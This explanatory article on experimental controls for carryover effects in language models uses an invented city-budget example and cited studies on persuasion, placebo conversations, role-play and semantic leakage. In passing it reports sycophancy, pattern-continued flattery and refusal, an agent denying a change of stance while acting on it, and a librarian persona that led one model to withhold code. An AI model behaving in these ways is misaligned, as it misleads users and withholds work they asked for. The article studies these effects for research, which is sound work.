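# Experimental controls for separating stance transfer from priming and context leakage in language models

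## What a carryover experiment claims, and what else could produce its result

A carryover experiment tests whether an earlier part of a conversation with a language model changes how the model handles a later, different task. Researchers who find such a change usually infer that the model adopted a position in the earlier part and then acted on it. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot support that inference, because earlier text can change later output in several ways that don't involve adopting a position.

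Suppose that a user spends an hour arguing to a model that a city may not make animals suffer for human convenience. The model resists at first but eventually agrees. The user then asks it to divide a city's budget of 100 million dollars among its departments. The model gives 7 per cent of the money to lines that protect animals, such as the pound, wildlife crossings and humane pest control, compared with 4 per cent in a fresh conversation. These figures are invented, but the situation is realistic enough. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) point out in *Assert, don't describe* that people rarely ask a model about animal welfare directly, so they encounter its stance through its answers on related topics such as recipes, pet care and food policy.

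A stance is a position on a question that a model expresses and that predicts the direction of its answers. The induction is the part of the conversation meant to change the stance. Here it is an argument, but in other experiments it is an essay, a role or a long reading. The probe task is the later task on which the experimenter looks for an effect, here the budget. The result is stance transfer if the strict view itself produced the extra three points, and context leakage if the earlier text produced them in a way that does not depend on the model having adopted a stance.

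### Why earlier text can reach a later answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it. That text sits in the context window, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* defines as everything the model can look back on while generating, plus the text it generates. Each message and reply is added to the window, and the software sends the whole window through the model again at every turn. The window of current flagship Claude models holds up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

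When the model starts on the budget, the hour of discussion about animals is part of its input, just as the list of departments is. The model may give the old argument very little weight, but nothing guarantees that the weight is zero. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, so the model that "came round" to the strict view differs from the model that never heard of it only in its input text. A new conversation removes the view unless the product keeps notes. Anthropic describes a memory feature in which Claude writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next. An experimenter using a chat product may therefore have earlier text in a conversation that looks empty.

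### The three stages

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, describe the usual design. The experimenter measures the model's answers, runs the induction, then measures the answers again with the same task. The task may be to give an opinion or to take an action that implies one. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy with veganism. In the paper's notation, *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *c* the accumulated text. A shift is the change from p(y | x, ∅), the distribution of answers with no earlier text, to p(y | x, c).

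The difference between opinion and action matters because an AI agent can deny any change of position while making different choices, as Geng writes in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier tests of animal-welfare attitudes for scoring what models write without testing what they do when they have tools. The city budget is even further removed from the induction, since nobody argued about budgets, which makes a positive result more interesting but also leaves more room for other explanations.

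The experimenter runs the probe task many times after a given kind of earlier text and scores every output. Y(condition) is the average score. In the example, Y(none) = 4 and Y(strict) = 7, so the shift is Y(strict) − Y(none) = 3 percentage points. Statisticians use this notation for the outcome a person would show under a given treatment, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) applies it to texts as treatments and readers as the people treated. A person cannot unread a text, so nobody can observe the same reader in both conditions. With a model, the experimenter can start afresh for every run, which makes both averages observable apart from sampling noise.

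The subtraction shows that the conversation as a whole moved the budget. It is silent on what in the conversation did so.

### The objection that every shift is a context effect

One could argue that "stance transfer" is only a flattering name for the effect any earlier text has, because the model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation and only the text varies. Every shift within the conversation would then be a context effect by definition, leaving nothing further to ask. In the dispute over GPT-4o's essays, critics made this argument with the phrase "context window effects", which Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) quote in *Reply to Cummins et al*.

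There is theory on the objector's side. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model all text in the window as evidence about "latent concepts", such as the kind of character whose words the model is producing. For a concept *c*, its complement *c′* and earlier text *x*,

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

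The first term on the right is how probable the concept was before the conversation began. The second is how much better the earlier text fits the concept than its complement. A careful argument, a run of examples and a stray phrase would all act through that second term, with no separate term for persuasion. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines persuasion as any power of a context to change the answer. By that definition, telling a model to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog can persuade it.

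The objection's premise is true, but its conclusion does not follow. Every drug in a tablet may act through the bloodstream, and it is still useful to know which ingredient has the effect. In a conversation, the effect could come from the earlier text's words, its length, its implied instructions or the position it supports, and the equation is compatible with any of these. An hour of argument about animals is evidence for several concepts at once, including "this conversation is about animals", "this user likes animal-friendly answers", "the assistant here gives in to pressure" and "the assistant here thinks that animals may not suffer for convenience". Most of these could raise the pound's share of the budget, but they lead to different answers on other tasks.

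Lin and colleagues give the distinction a formal shape. They split a text into a focal property *a*, which is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not, and the rest of the text. In ordinary writing the two travel together: a text that supports the strict view also tends to dwell on suffering and to sound indignant. A comparison of ordinary texts with and without the property therefore mixes its effect with that of its companions. The isolated effect is

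τ = E[Y(a = 1, rest) − Y(a = 0, rest)],

where the rest of the text follows the same distribution on both sides.

The objection is partly right. The calculation needs overlap, meaning that for any version of "the rest", a text could either have the focal property or lack it. This is impossible if "the rest" includes every word, because a text supports a position through its words. An experimenter can therefore separate the position only from a list of named properties. If the list omits something influential, the estimate will be wrong, so the strength of a stance transfer claim depends on how complete the list is.

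### What counts as stance transfer

To show stance transfer, an experiment has to show that the model's responses on a probe task change, that the change follows the direction of the induced position, and that matched text without that position does not produce the same change.

1. The change goes the way the position predicts. The strict view predicts more money for humane pest control, so Y(strict) must exceed Y(none). A budget that changes a great deal in no particular direction does not qualify.
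2. The change is larger than matched text produces. Let Y(matched) be the score after a conversation of similar length, topic, vocabulary and form that does not support the strict view. If Y(matched) = 6.5, only half a point of the original three can belong to the position.
3. The change appears on tasks where the position predicts it and is absent elsewhere. If the model ranks ten bridges for repair from their inspection reports, the ranking should be the same after the strict argument as after the matched conversation.

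The bridges have to be in a separate task from the budget. Budget shares add up to 100, so extra money for animals must come from another line, and a decrease in that line is not a sign of leakage. The main candidates for matched text are placebo persuasion, which is a conversation of the same form and length without the arguments for the tested position, and the mirror condition, which uses the same induction for the opposite position.

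Of the three, selectivity is probably the easiest to leave out. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows the kind of error that testing for it can catch, though the beliefs in that study came from training rather than conversation. The researchers assigned each task in advance to the pair of beliefs that ought to affect it. Several other measures, including confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed with a belief's positive or negative tone regardless of its content. Someone who tested a negative belief on only one of those measures could have mistaken an effect of its tone for an effect of its content.

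Requiring a shift to be selective can lead an experimenter to reject a real transfer. A strict moral view, for example, might make a model more scrupulous about everything, including bridges. A shift that fails the test can also still be harmful. If a city treasurer's draft budget moved by three points, the treasurer has a problem whether the cause was a stance or a repeated word.

None of this requires the model to believe anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is hard to tell a changed belief from role-play or from obedience to an instruction. Their working view, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. On that view, a stance that transfers across enough tasks begins to count as a belief.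 Someone who thinks that belief needs an inner representation of the thing believed will want a different kind of evidence, which testing more tasks can't provide.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set the philosophical dispute aside and measure how well a model's degree of belief, a single number inferred from its answers to some prompts, predicts its answers to others. They also ask whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation. In a carryover experiment, it is safer to attribute the belief to the conversation, since the model's parameters never changed.

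Asking a model for its reasons is an unreliable way to learn what influenced its answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a simple statistical model to the choices of several language models between pairs of options. The statistical model predicted about 80 per cent of new choices, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the language model named only 61 per cent of the time. A model's statement that the talk about animals did or did not affect its budget is therefore weak evidence.

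### The rival explanations

Priming is context leakage through words, topics or emotional tone that the earlier text made more likely. Demand characteristics are cues from which the subject of an experiment can infer what behaviour the experimenter expects. Pattern continuation means producing more answers of the kind already in the conversation. The table compares stance transfer with these three explanations and two simpler ones.

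| Explanation | What in the earlier text does the work | Prediction for the city budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stance transfer | The position it supports | More money for whatever spares animals, even where the budget does not mention them, as in the school-meals contract. The opposite argument has the opposite effect. |
| Priming by words | Repeated words | Lines whose names echo the argument gain. If "shelter" came up often, the shelter for homeless people gains too. |
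| Priming by topic | The subject of animals | Every animal line gains, including the police horses that the strict view would retire, whichever side the argument favoured. |
| Priming by tone | Grim or alarming language | More money for reserves and inspections of all kinds. An equally grim talk about fire safety does the same. |
| Demand characteristics | Hints about what the user wants | Animal lines gain while the budget seems to be for the same user, and stop gaining when the request plainly comes from someone with other wishes. |
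| Pattern continuation | The model's run of concessions | The model gives in to whatever budget the user proposes, including one that closes the pound. |
| Length | The sheer amount of text | A cruder budget, with round figures and forgotten departments. An hour about chess does the same. |
| Earlier answer | The first budget, if it is still in the window | The second budget stays close to the first and hides a change that would otherwise appear. |

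Some evidence supports each kind of rival explanation. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give higher probability to tokens already in the context, even a single word chosen at random. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, found that accounts of failures made models more cautious and that neutral text on a topic could shift a preference. In their shopping task, reviews of the worse product made models more likely to choose it, whether the reviews praised or criticised it. A model that gives extra money to animals might therefore be responding to the mention of animals rather than agreeing with the case for them.

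Smith and colleagues observe that language models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play along, an example of demand characteristics. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) document pattern continuation, in which a model that has refused or flattered once becomes more likely to do so again. They call this "carryover effects", a narrower use of the term than the one here. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) treats length as a separate influence, using some conversations made of empty procedural confirmations and others that stay on topic. *DelusionEval* (2026) also separates the amount of earlier conversation from how often the behaviour in question had already occurred in it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that placing a model's own previous response in the context could change the opinion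 it gave next.

Several of these causes can act in one conversation, and their effects may differ. A long argument might raise the pound's share through its topic while its length makes the whole budget cruder. The size of the shift is therefore little help in identifying its cause. An experimenter who scores only the pound's share cannot separate stance, topic and the user's apparent wishes, because all of them raise it. The explanations predict different results for the homeless shelter, the police horses, the school-meals contract and the bridges.

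## Choosing comparison conditions and placebo persuasion

The comparison condition determines which effect an experiment measures. In the city example, the rise of 3 percentage points over a fresh conversation measures the effect of the whole conversation, while the rise of half a point over a matched conversation measures the effect of whatever the matched one lacked.

Six comparisons are worth considering, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: no earlier text, neutral filler, a balanced discussion of the topic, arguments from another topic, arguments for the opposite position, and the same arguments read without agreement. The order is rough partly because the balanced discussion and the arguments from another topic control for different things, so neither can replace the other. If the original persuasion was about animals, a balanced discussion of animals controls for its subject,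 while an hour of argument about parking controls for its form, including the one-sided pressure.

### No earlier text, and neutral filler

A run with no earlier text controls only for the model's existing habits. If the model gives animals 4 per cent of the budget anyway, those 4 points are not an effect of the argument. The run doesn't rule out any other explanation, such as repeated words or the length of the text, and the comparison fails if a memory feature has put old notes into the "empty" context window. The run is still necessary because it shows whether the induction had an effect. If it had none, a placebo usually has nothing to reproduce. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language models acting as judges were right in 45.0 per cent of cases without an explanation, 47.9 per cent with a real explanation and 45.8 per cent with a placebo explanation. None of these differences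 was statistically significant, so the placebo did about as well as the real explanation only because neither had a detectable effect.

Neutral filler matches the induction in length and layout, but its subject is unrelated to the probe task. Comparing the two controls for the effects of length and of having a prior conversation. Any difference that remains could still come from the induction's subject, vocabulary, tone or pressure to agree. The safest filler contains no judgements, since praise or blame can carry over even from an unrelated subject.

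Experiments on human persuasion use a similar control. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models. Three quarters discussed a set of policy proposals and the rest chatted about travel. The travel group mattered because half of the twelve topics concerned chatbots, and merely using a chatbot might change someone's opinion of them. Among people who discussed the proposals, but not in the travel group, opinions moved in broadly the same directions as in earlier polls of citizens who had deliberated together. The control also weakened the evidence that the policy conversations made opinions more spread out, since the before-and-after increase was statistically significant but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07).

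In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Their experiments included 76,977 people in Britain.

Experiments on models can also use random assignment and an identical conversation partner, but some of the reasons for using a chat about travel as the control no longer apply. A person may keep thinking about a policy between two questionnaires, or remember the first while filling in the second, and the travel chat lets the experimenter subtract these effects. A fresh run of a model has no earlier questionnaire to remember. More importantly, the human trials measure opinions on the issue that people have just discussed, so discussing the issue is the treatment and there is little need to separate the arguments from their subject. Separating them is the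 main difficulty in the city experiment, and a chat about travel does not help with it.

Filler can also affect results. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four system prompts. One prompt contained no persona, two described software engineers and one described a research librarian. The researchers intended the librarian's biography, which was of matched length and did not mention programming, as a control for length and content. On Claude Opus, it lowered the average share of tests passed from 0.92 to 0.67, the largest change in correctness in the study. Of the 60 replies, 55 included a disclaimer that a librarian was speaking, and 12 contained no code. GPT-5.5 wrote the code, and its average barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95.

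The researchers counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, and the difference in correctness between the two models is not statistically reliable once the analysis accounts for there being only twelve tasks. Still, the choice of comparison reverses the result. Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.87 as the two engineers, which is about 0.2 higher than it scored as the librarian but slightly lower than it scored with no persona.

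Before collecting data, Salomon and colleagues planned a check that catches this. They would count the librarian as equivalent to no persona if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standardised difference lay between −0.3 and +0.3. On Claude Opus, the estimated difference was −0.81 for correctness and −0.90 for length, so the librarian did not meet this criterion. On GPT-5.5, the test was inconclusive. An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference between filler and no text.

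### Balanced discussion and borrowed arguments

A balanced discussion gives the case for and against the strict view at equal length and ends without a verdict. Using it as the comparison condition controls for the subject and much of the vocabulary, but not for the user's evident wishes, the one-sidedness of the text or the model's concessions.

A balanced discussion can itself shift a model's stance. A model that starts out sympathetic to animals may move towards the middle after reading the other side, which pushes Y(balanced) below what the subject alone would produce and makes the strict argument's effect look larger than it is. A balanced discussion may also draw shorter replies, because a list of considerations gives the model less to answer than a user who keeps pressing. The context window then contains less text written by the model. An experimenter can check for this by comparing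 reply lengths.

A placebo that argues about another topic comes closer to the form of persuasion. The user might spend the same amount of time convincing the model that the city should abolish free parking, with as many objections and concessions. Comparing against this placebo controls for the effects of being argued with and of giving in, but not for those of the original subject and its vocabulary, so it works best alongside a balanced discussion of that subject. The placebo can fail if the experimenter shuffles ready-made arguments, because the model may then get a question unrelated to the preceding text, and the mismatch may affect its answer.

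*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) used shuffled arguments of this kind. It covered 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, was a good religious event. The 132 one-sentence arguments all supported one side. Five models answered each question 50 times in every condition, and the study used the majority answer. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, so the 50 answers were probably close to identical. The effective sample is therefore about 30 questions per model, and each question accounts for 3.33 percentage points.

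The arguments came either as a block of text or as a dialogue in which the model appeared to have agreed with each one. The control replaced them with arguments for another question, either from the same class (history, politics or religion) or from a different one. The paper emphasises how much agreement falls after the switch. Subtracting that fall from the gain produced by the relevant arguments gives Y(placebo) − Y(none), which is more useful for judging the placebo. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 13 more questions after a block of relevant arguments, but that gain disappeared when the arguments came from another question in the same class, so the placebo effect was zero.

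The table does this for every cell where the model answered the question directly. Each entry shows the changes from the no-argument baseline, in number of questions out of 30, for relevant arguments / switched arguments from the same class / switched arguments from another class.

| Model | "Yes", dialogue | "Yes", block | "I agree", dialogue | "I agree", block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +1 / −3 / −3 | +14 / +2 / +1 | +16 / +1 / +1 | +11 / +2 / +1 |
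| Llama 3.3 70B | +10 / −1 / +2 | +10 / −1 / −1 | +12 / +1 / 0 | +13 / 0 / −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 / −3 / −3 | +7 / −4 / −5 | +8 / +1 / −1 | +4 / −1 / −1 |
| Mistral 7B | +1 / +1 / 0 | +3 / 0 / 0 | +4 / +4 / +1 | +16 / +16 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +4 / +4 / +3 | +6 / 0 / −5 | +12 / +12 / +5 | +3 / +3 / 0 |

For gpt-oss-120b and the two Llama models, the placebo effect lies between −5 and +2 questions, while relevant arguments gained up to 16. This is good evidence that those models responded to something specific to the relevant arguments. However, when the placebo itself reduces agreement, measuring against it makes the gain look larger. Llama 3.1 8B said yes to 5 questions without any arguments, to only 1 after a block of irrelevant arguments from the same class, and to 12 after the relevant arguments. That is a gain of 11 questions over the placebo but 7 over no text, and the difference of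 4 is the drop in agreement caused by the placebo.

Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B are harder to interpret because their results for the "I agree" wording may contain a copying error. The published figures for agreement, disagreement and neutral answers are identical for the original arguments and for irrelevant arguments from the same class. Taken at face value, this means the content of the arguments contributed nothing to the gain, which was 16 questions in one case, contrary to the paper's conclusion that switching consistently reduces the effect. Results from a second wording, which stated the view and asked the model to confirm it, also suggest an error. With that wording, a switch within the class cut Mistral's largest gain from 19 questions to 1 and Gemma's from 14 to 2.

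Cisneros-Velarde infers that the content of the arguments changed the answers, and that sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, did not. Switching to arguments about another question doesn't quite establish this, because it also removes any sign of what the user thinks about the tested question. In one sample prompt, the block of arguments states the conclusion just before the model is asked about it, so some answers may simply repeat a sentence. The test shows that relevant arguments change answers to the question they address, which is necessary for stance transfer, but it doesn't measure their effect on a budget.

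### The mirror condition and the two contrasts

In the city example, the mirror condition is an hour of argument that a city may put human convenience before animals. This removes whatever works alike on both sides, including length, subject, being argued with and giving in. The experimenter now has two contrasts to choose from:

placebo contrast = Y(pro) − Y(placebo)

mirror contrast = ½ [Y(pro) − Y(con)]

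The half is there because the difference between the two arms contains the effect of the position twice, once in each direction. To see what cancels, let b be the score with no earlier text, g the effect of any argument about animals, s the effect of the position, and w the effect of the words and tone peculiar to each side. If these effects simply add up,

Y(pro) = b + g + s + w(pro)

Y(con) = b + g − s + w(con)

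½ [Y(pro) − Y(con)] = s + ½ [w(pro) − w(con)].

The mirror contrast is attractive because it removes both b and g without requiring a neutral text. The placebo contrast removes g only to the extent that the placebo reproduces it.

Suppose that animals get 7 per cent of the money after the strict argument, 6 per cent after the opposite argument and 4 per cent with an empty window. The mirror contrast, which is half the difference between the two arguments, is 0.5 percentage points. The average of the two arms is 6.5 per cent, which is 2.5 points above the empty window. Most of the original 3-point shift therefore came from arguing about animals at all, since even the argument against them raised their share.

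The remaining half point could come entirely from the position or entirely from the wording. The position may have moved the budget by half a point in each direction. Or the strict side's talk of cages and pain may have added half a point, while the other side's talk of jobs and costs took half a point away. Both explanations produce 7 and 6. Valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the language is) and vocabulary usually differ between opposing arguments, so their effects do not cancel. The experimenter has to match them separately by writing both sides in the same words and tone as far as possible.

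The equations also assume that the two arguments are equally effective. A model whose answers already favour animals can move much further away from the strict view than towards it. If the strict argument adds 0.1 and the opposite one subtracts 0.9, the mirror contrast is again half a point, but nearly all of it comes from the opposite argument, whose effect is not the one being studied. Some models may also refuse to accept the opposite view, so that one arm ends in agreement and the other in disagreement. It helps to ask the model for its position after each induction, in separate runs so that the question and answer are not in the context window during the probe task.

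Mirror arms, which argue opposite sides, need the same procedure throughout. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. In the first three studies, only participants who heard the case for the theory went on to have a corrective conversation and rate their belief again, so those final ratings had no counterpart in the other arm. The fourth study gave both arms the correction and the extra rating.

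### Reading without agreeing

The control closest to the induction contains the same arguments and leaves out only the model's agreement. For example, the user might paste in the whole case for the strict view and ask the model to correct the spelling. Both conditions then share the same subject, vocabulary, valence and position, so any difference in later answers comes from the model having agreed, from differences in the form of the conversation, or both.

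Subtracting the reading condition can remove a real effect of the stance, because a model may adopt the strict view merely from reading the case for it, which would shift the budget in that condition too. A difference of zero is therefore compatible with both complete stance transfer and none. The comparison is useful for testing the narrower question of whether agreement adds anything beyond reading. The dispute over GPT-4o's essays involves a related control, who wrote the essay.

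Cisneros-Velarde's two formats come close to this design, since the model has only read the arguments in the block but has apparently agreed with those in the dialogue. Agreement had no consistent effect. With the "I agree" wording, it raised the gain from 11 questions to 16 for gpt-oss-120b, from 4 to 8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3 to 12 for Gemma, but it made almost no difference for Llama 3.3 70B and cut the gain from 16 to 4 for Mistral. With yes-or-no answers, gpt-oss-120b gained 14 questions from the block and only 1 from the dialogue. The experimenter had also written the agreement into the transcript, so the models never had to be persuaded.

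Human trials are a looser parallel. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points and that a conversation with the model moved them by 3.6 points more. The conversations were longer and contained different text, so the extra 3.6 points combine the effect of taking part in a conversation with the effect of reading more arguments.

### A ladder of placebos for role-play

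Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran several of these controls side by side, using a role as the induction. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, they collected false statements the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A general tendency to accept falsehoods should affect both kinds of statement, and only the role should produce a difference between them.

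The researchers induced the roles in four ways. They described the persona in a system prompt, put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context window without naming the person, fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, or used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written account of a character's voice and outlook and on self-descriptions in that character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject, here bad medical advice, makes a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects too. Only the system prompt and the biographical facts leave the model's parameters unchanged, as an ordinary conversation does.

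They then tested for belief with a truth probe and behavioural tests. A truth probe (not to be confused with a probe task) is a statistical classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score how closely a statement resembles the true statements in the classifier's training data. The behavioural tests inserted one of the persona's false beliefs into the conversation as the model's own statement. In the challenge test, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The reasoning test most resembles a probe task, though it stays near the original claim.

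The models adopted their personas' identities but largely not their beliefs. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona every time. However, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training on answers in character raised the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. The trained models defended those beliefs in 14 per cent of challenges and reasoned from them 34 per cent of the time, often retracting a claim while still speaking as the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow. Open Character Training had a stronger effect. It raised false beliefs by 0.12, and the models defended 62 per cent of them and used 70 per cent in reasoning. Emergent misalignment raised falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of false claims and reasoned from 82 per cent.

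That last comparison needs its own control. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates on every subject, including plain facts, so part of the 56 per cent reflects a general tendency to defend false claims. The researchers also acknowledge that the truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. Still, the two kinds of evidence agree on role-play. This matters for carryover experiments that use a role as the induction, because a model can state a position fluently in character and mostly not reason from it a moment later.

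Role-play did leave a trace in the truth scores. With 32 biographical facts in the window of Llama 3.3 70B, the scores of all false statements fell, but those the persona would have believed fell by 0.50 in the classifier's raw units and the others by 1.38. The difference, 0.88, is what the paper calls a protection gap. The main text states that neutral facts and shuffled biographies "do not reproduce the effect". The appendix gives the gap for each kind of text:

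| Text before the statements | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the matching persona | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about other personas, shuffled | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral text copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

On Llama, the main text's statement is true only in the sense that no control reproduces the whole effect. Neutral facts produce about two fifths of it, and shuffled biographies produce about three quarters, with a positive gap for all 15 personas. Only 0.21 of the 0.88 effect comes from using the matching person's facts. According to the appendix, biographical facts of any kind seem to favour historical beliefs. On Qwen the statement holds, since only the matching facts produce a positive gap.

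The Llama figures have a further problem. A language model processes text in successive layers, and researchers can apply the classifier at any of them. The value of 0.88 comes from layer 30, whereas the main text gives a gap of 0.46 at layer 56 for the same 32 facts. According to the paper, layer 56 is preferable because the classifier at layers 24 to 30 tells true statements from false ones no better than chance in chat-formatted text. The Llama controls were therefore probably run at a layer where the classifier does not work in the relevant format. They cannot show how much of the gap at layer 56 a placebo would produce.

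Qwen's results show how much can depend on the choice of filler. The matching facts beat the Wikipedia text by 1.34 and the GPT-written facts by 3.42, although both texts were supposed to be neutral. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between the fillers is unlikely to be due to chance. Survey researchers have had the same problem. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that published experiments use placebos inconsistently, and recommended averaging over many of them when nobody knows which side effects a placebo should reproduce. They generated theirs with GPT-2, an early language model. When the subject is a model, extra runs take little effort, so an experimenter can also report the result for each placebo separately, since an average alone would hide a filler that behaves as the GPT-written facts did with Qwen.

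## Ruling out shared words and topics

The mirror condition left half a percentage point of the city budget unexplained because the opposing arguments differed in words and tone as well as position. A careless grader can mistake priming by words, topic or tone (lexical, topical or valence priming) for a stance.

Suppose that, after an hour of argument for the strict view, the model writes notes to go with its budget. Through lexical priming, it recommends "humane staffing levels" at the tax office, and a grader who counts words like "humane" records concern for animals. Through topical priming, it funds pony rides at the summer fair, which the grader counts as spending on animals even though the strict view would forbid them. It also calls the state of the roads "cruel neglect", and the grader mistakes a tone carried over from the argument for moral seriousness.

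Putting a few neutral messages between the induction and the probe task may not remove priming. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models either an evocative paragraph, on a theme such as an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical specification. In both conditions, the models then received the same two turns of neutral technical text and the same creative task, such as inventing a name or a slogan. GPT-4o-mini compared the two outputs and scored the theme's influence from 0 to 100. The models' average scores were between 42 and 52, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both near 49. Some of this apparent influence may be chance resemblance, since GPT-4o-mini was checking for signs of the theme. Scoring pairs of control outputs in the same way would measure how much resemblance occurs by chance.

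Tone can carry over from a single sentence. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, asked twelve small Llama and Qwen models to complete phrases such as "Her passion is". They put a positive, neutral or negative sentence of about nine tokens before each phrase, such as one about losing keys. On the handwritten prompts, completions that followed an emotional sentence matched its tone more closely than completions without it in 65 to 77 per cent of cases, where chance is 50. Negative sentences generally had more effect than positive ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not reliably reduce the effect. Among six instruction-tuned models, the rate fell in two, rose in two and stayed the same in two. The baseline had no extra sentence, so part of the effect may come from adding any sentence, and the neutral sentences would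 have made a better baseline.

### Semantic leakage and the Leak-Rate

The usual measure of topical priming comes from *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the term "semantic leakage" for cases where a word's meaning unduly influences what the model writes. When a prompt said that a man liked yellow and asked for his job, GPT-4o answered that he was a school bus driver. When a prompt said that a man liked koalas, the answer for his favourite food was eucalyptus leaves.

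Their measure, the Leak-Rate, takes five steps:

1. Generate a continuation of a control prompt, such as "His favorite food is".
2. Generate a continuation of a test prompt that adds the concept, such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is".
3. Measure how similar each continuation is to the concept, "koalas". Software usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.
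4. Score the pair 1 if the test continuation is closer to the concept, 0 if the control continuation is closer, and 0.5 if they are equally close.
5. Average the scores over all pairs and express the result as a percentage.

In symbols, for *N* pairs,

Leak-Rate = (100 / N) × Σ sᵢ, where each sᵢ is 1, 0.5 or 0.

If the concept has no influence, the test continuation should be closer about as often as the control continuation. A Leak-Rate of 50 per cent therefore means no leakage. Here are five invented pairs, in which the test prompt first mentions that someone likes the animal:

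| Concept | Prompt | Control continuation (similarity) | Test continuation (similarity) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otters | The new park is called | Station Park (0.21) | Otter Bank (0.72) | 1 |
| Horses | The mayor's favourite film is | *Casablanca* (0.18) | *Seabiscuit* (0.55) | 1 |
| Bees | The library has bought | an atlas (0.14) | an atlas (0.14) | 0.5 |
| Pigeons | Her brother works as a | postman (0.29) | plumber (0.17) | 0 |
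| Cats | The street needs | new lamps (0.20) | wider pavements (0.22) | 1 |

The scores add up to 3.5, so the Leak-Rate is 3.5 / 5 = 70 per cent. This is weak evidence of leakage. Four of the pairs aren't tied, and four tosses of a fair coin give three or more heads 31 per cent of the time. The cat pair counts as much as the otter pair, although its two similarities differ by only 0.02 and wider pavements have nothing to do with cats. The Leak-Rate measures how often a concept has a detectable effect, but not how large the effect is.

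Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models on 109 prompts and computed similarity in three ways. Every combination of model and method gave a leakage rate above chance, from 61 to 86 per cent. GPT-4 scored 61 per cent with one method and 84 with another, so rates are comparable only when the method is the same. Human raters also found leakage, but their judgements agreed only moderately with the embeddings (a rank correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.68 between the two raters).

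A high leakage rate can result from appropriate use of the prompt. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) gives the example of a prompt in which a house is painted green and a continuation in which a woman sees a green house. The continuation counts as leakage even though it only refers back to the house.

A more serious problem for a carryover experiment is that the Leak-Rate does not distinguish between opposing positions on the same topic. A budget that doubles the pound's funding and one that closes the pound are both about animals. The Leak-Rate can show that the strict argument and its mirror both draw the model towards animals, but the experimenter has to score the model's position separately.

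### Changing who holds the view

The koala answer could be a reasonable guess about a man who likes koalas. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by giving the interest to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They built 246 prompts in three versions, using the same pronoun in both sentences, the same name in both, or different names. They sampled each prompt ten times at three temperatures from eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

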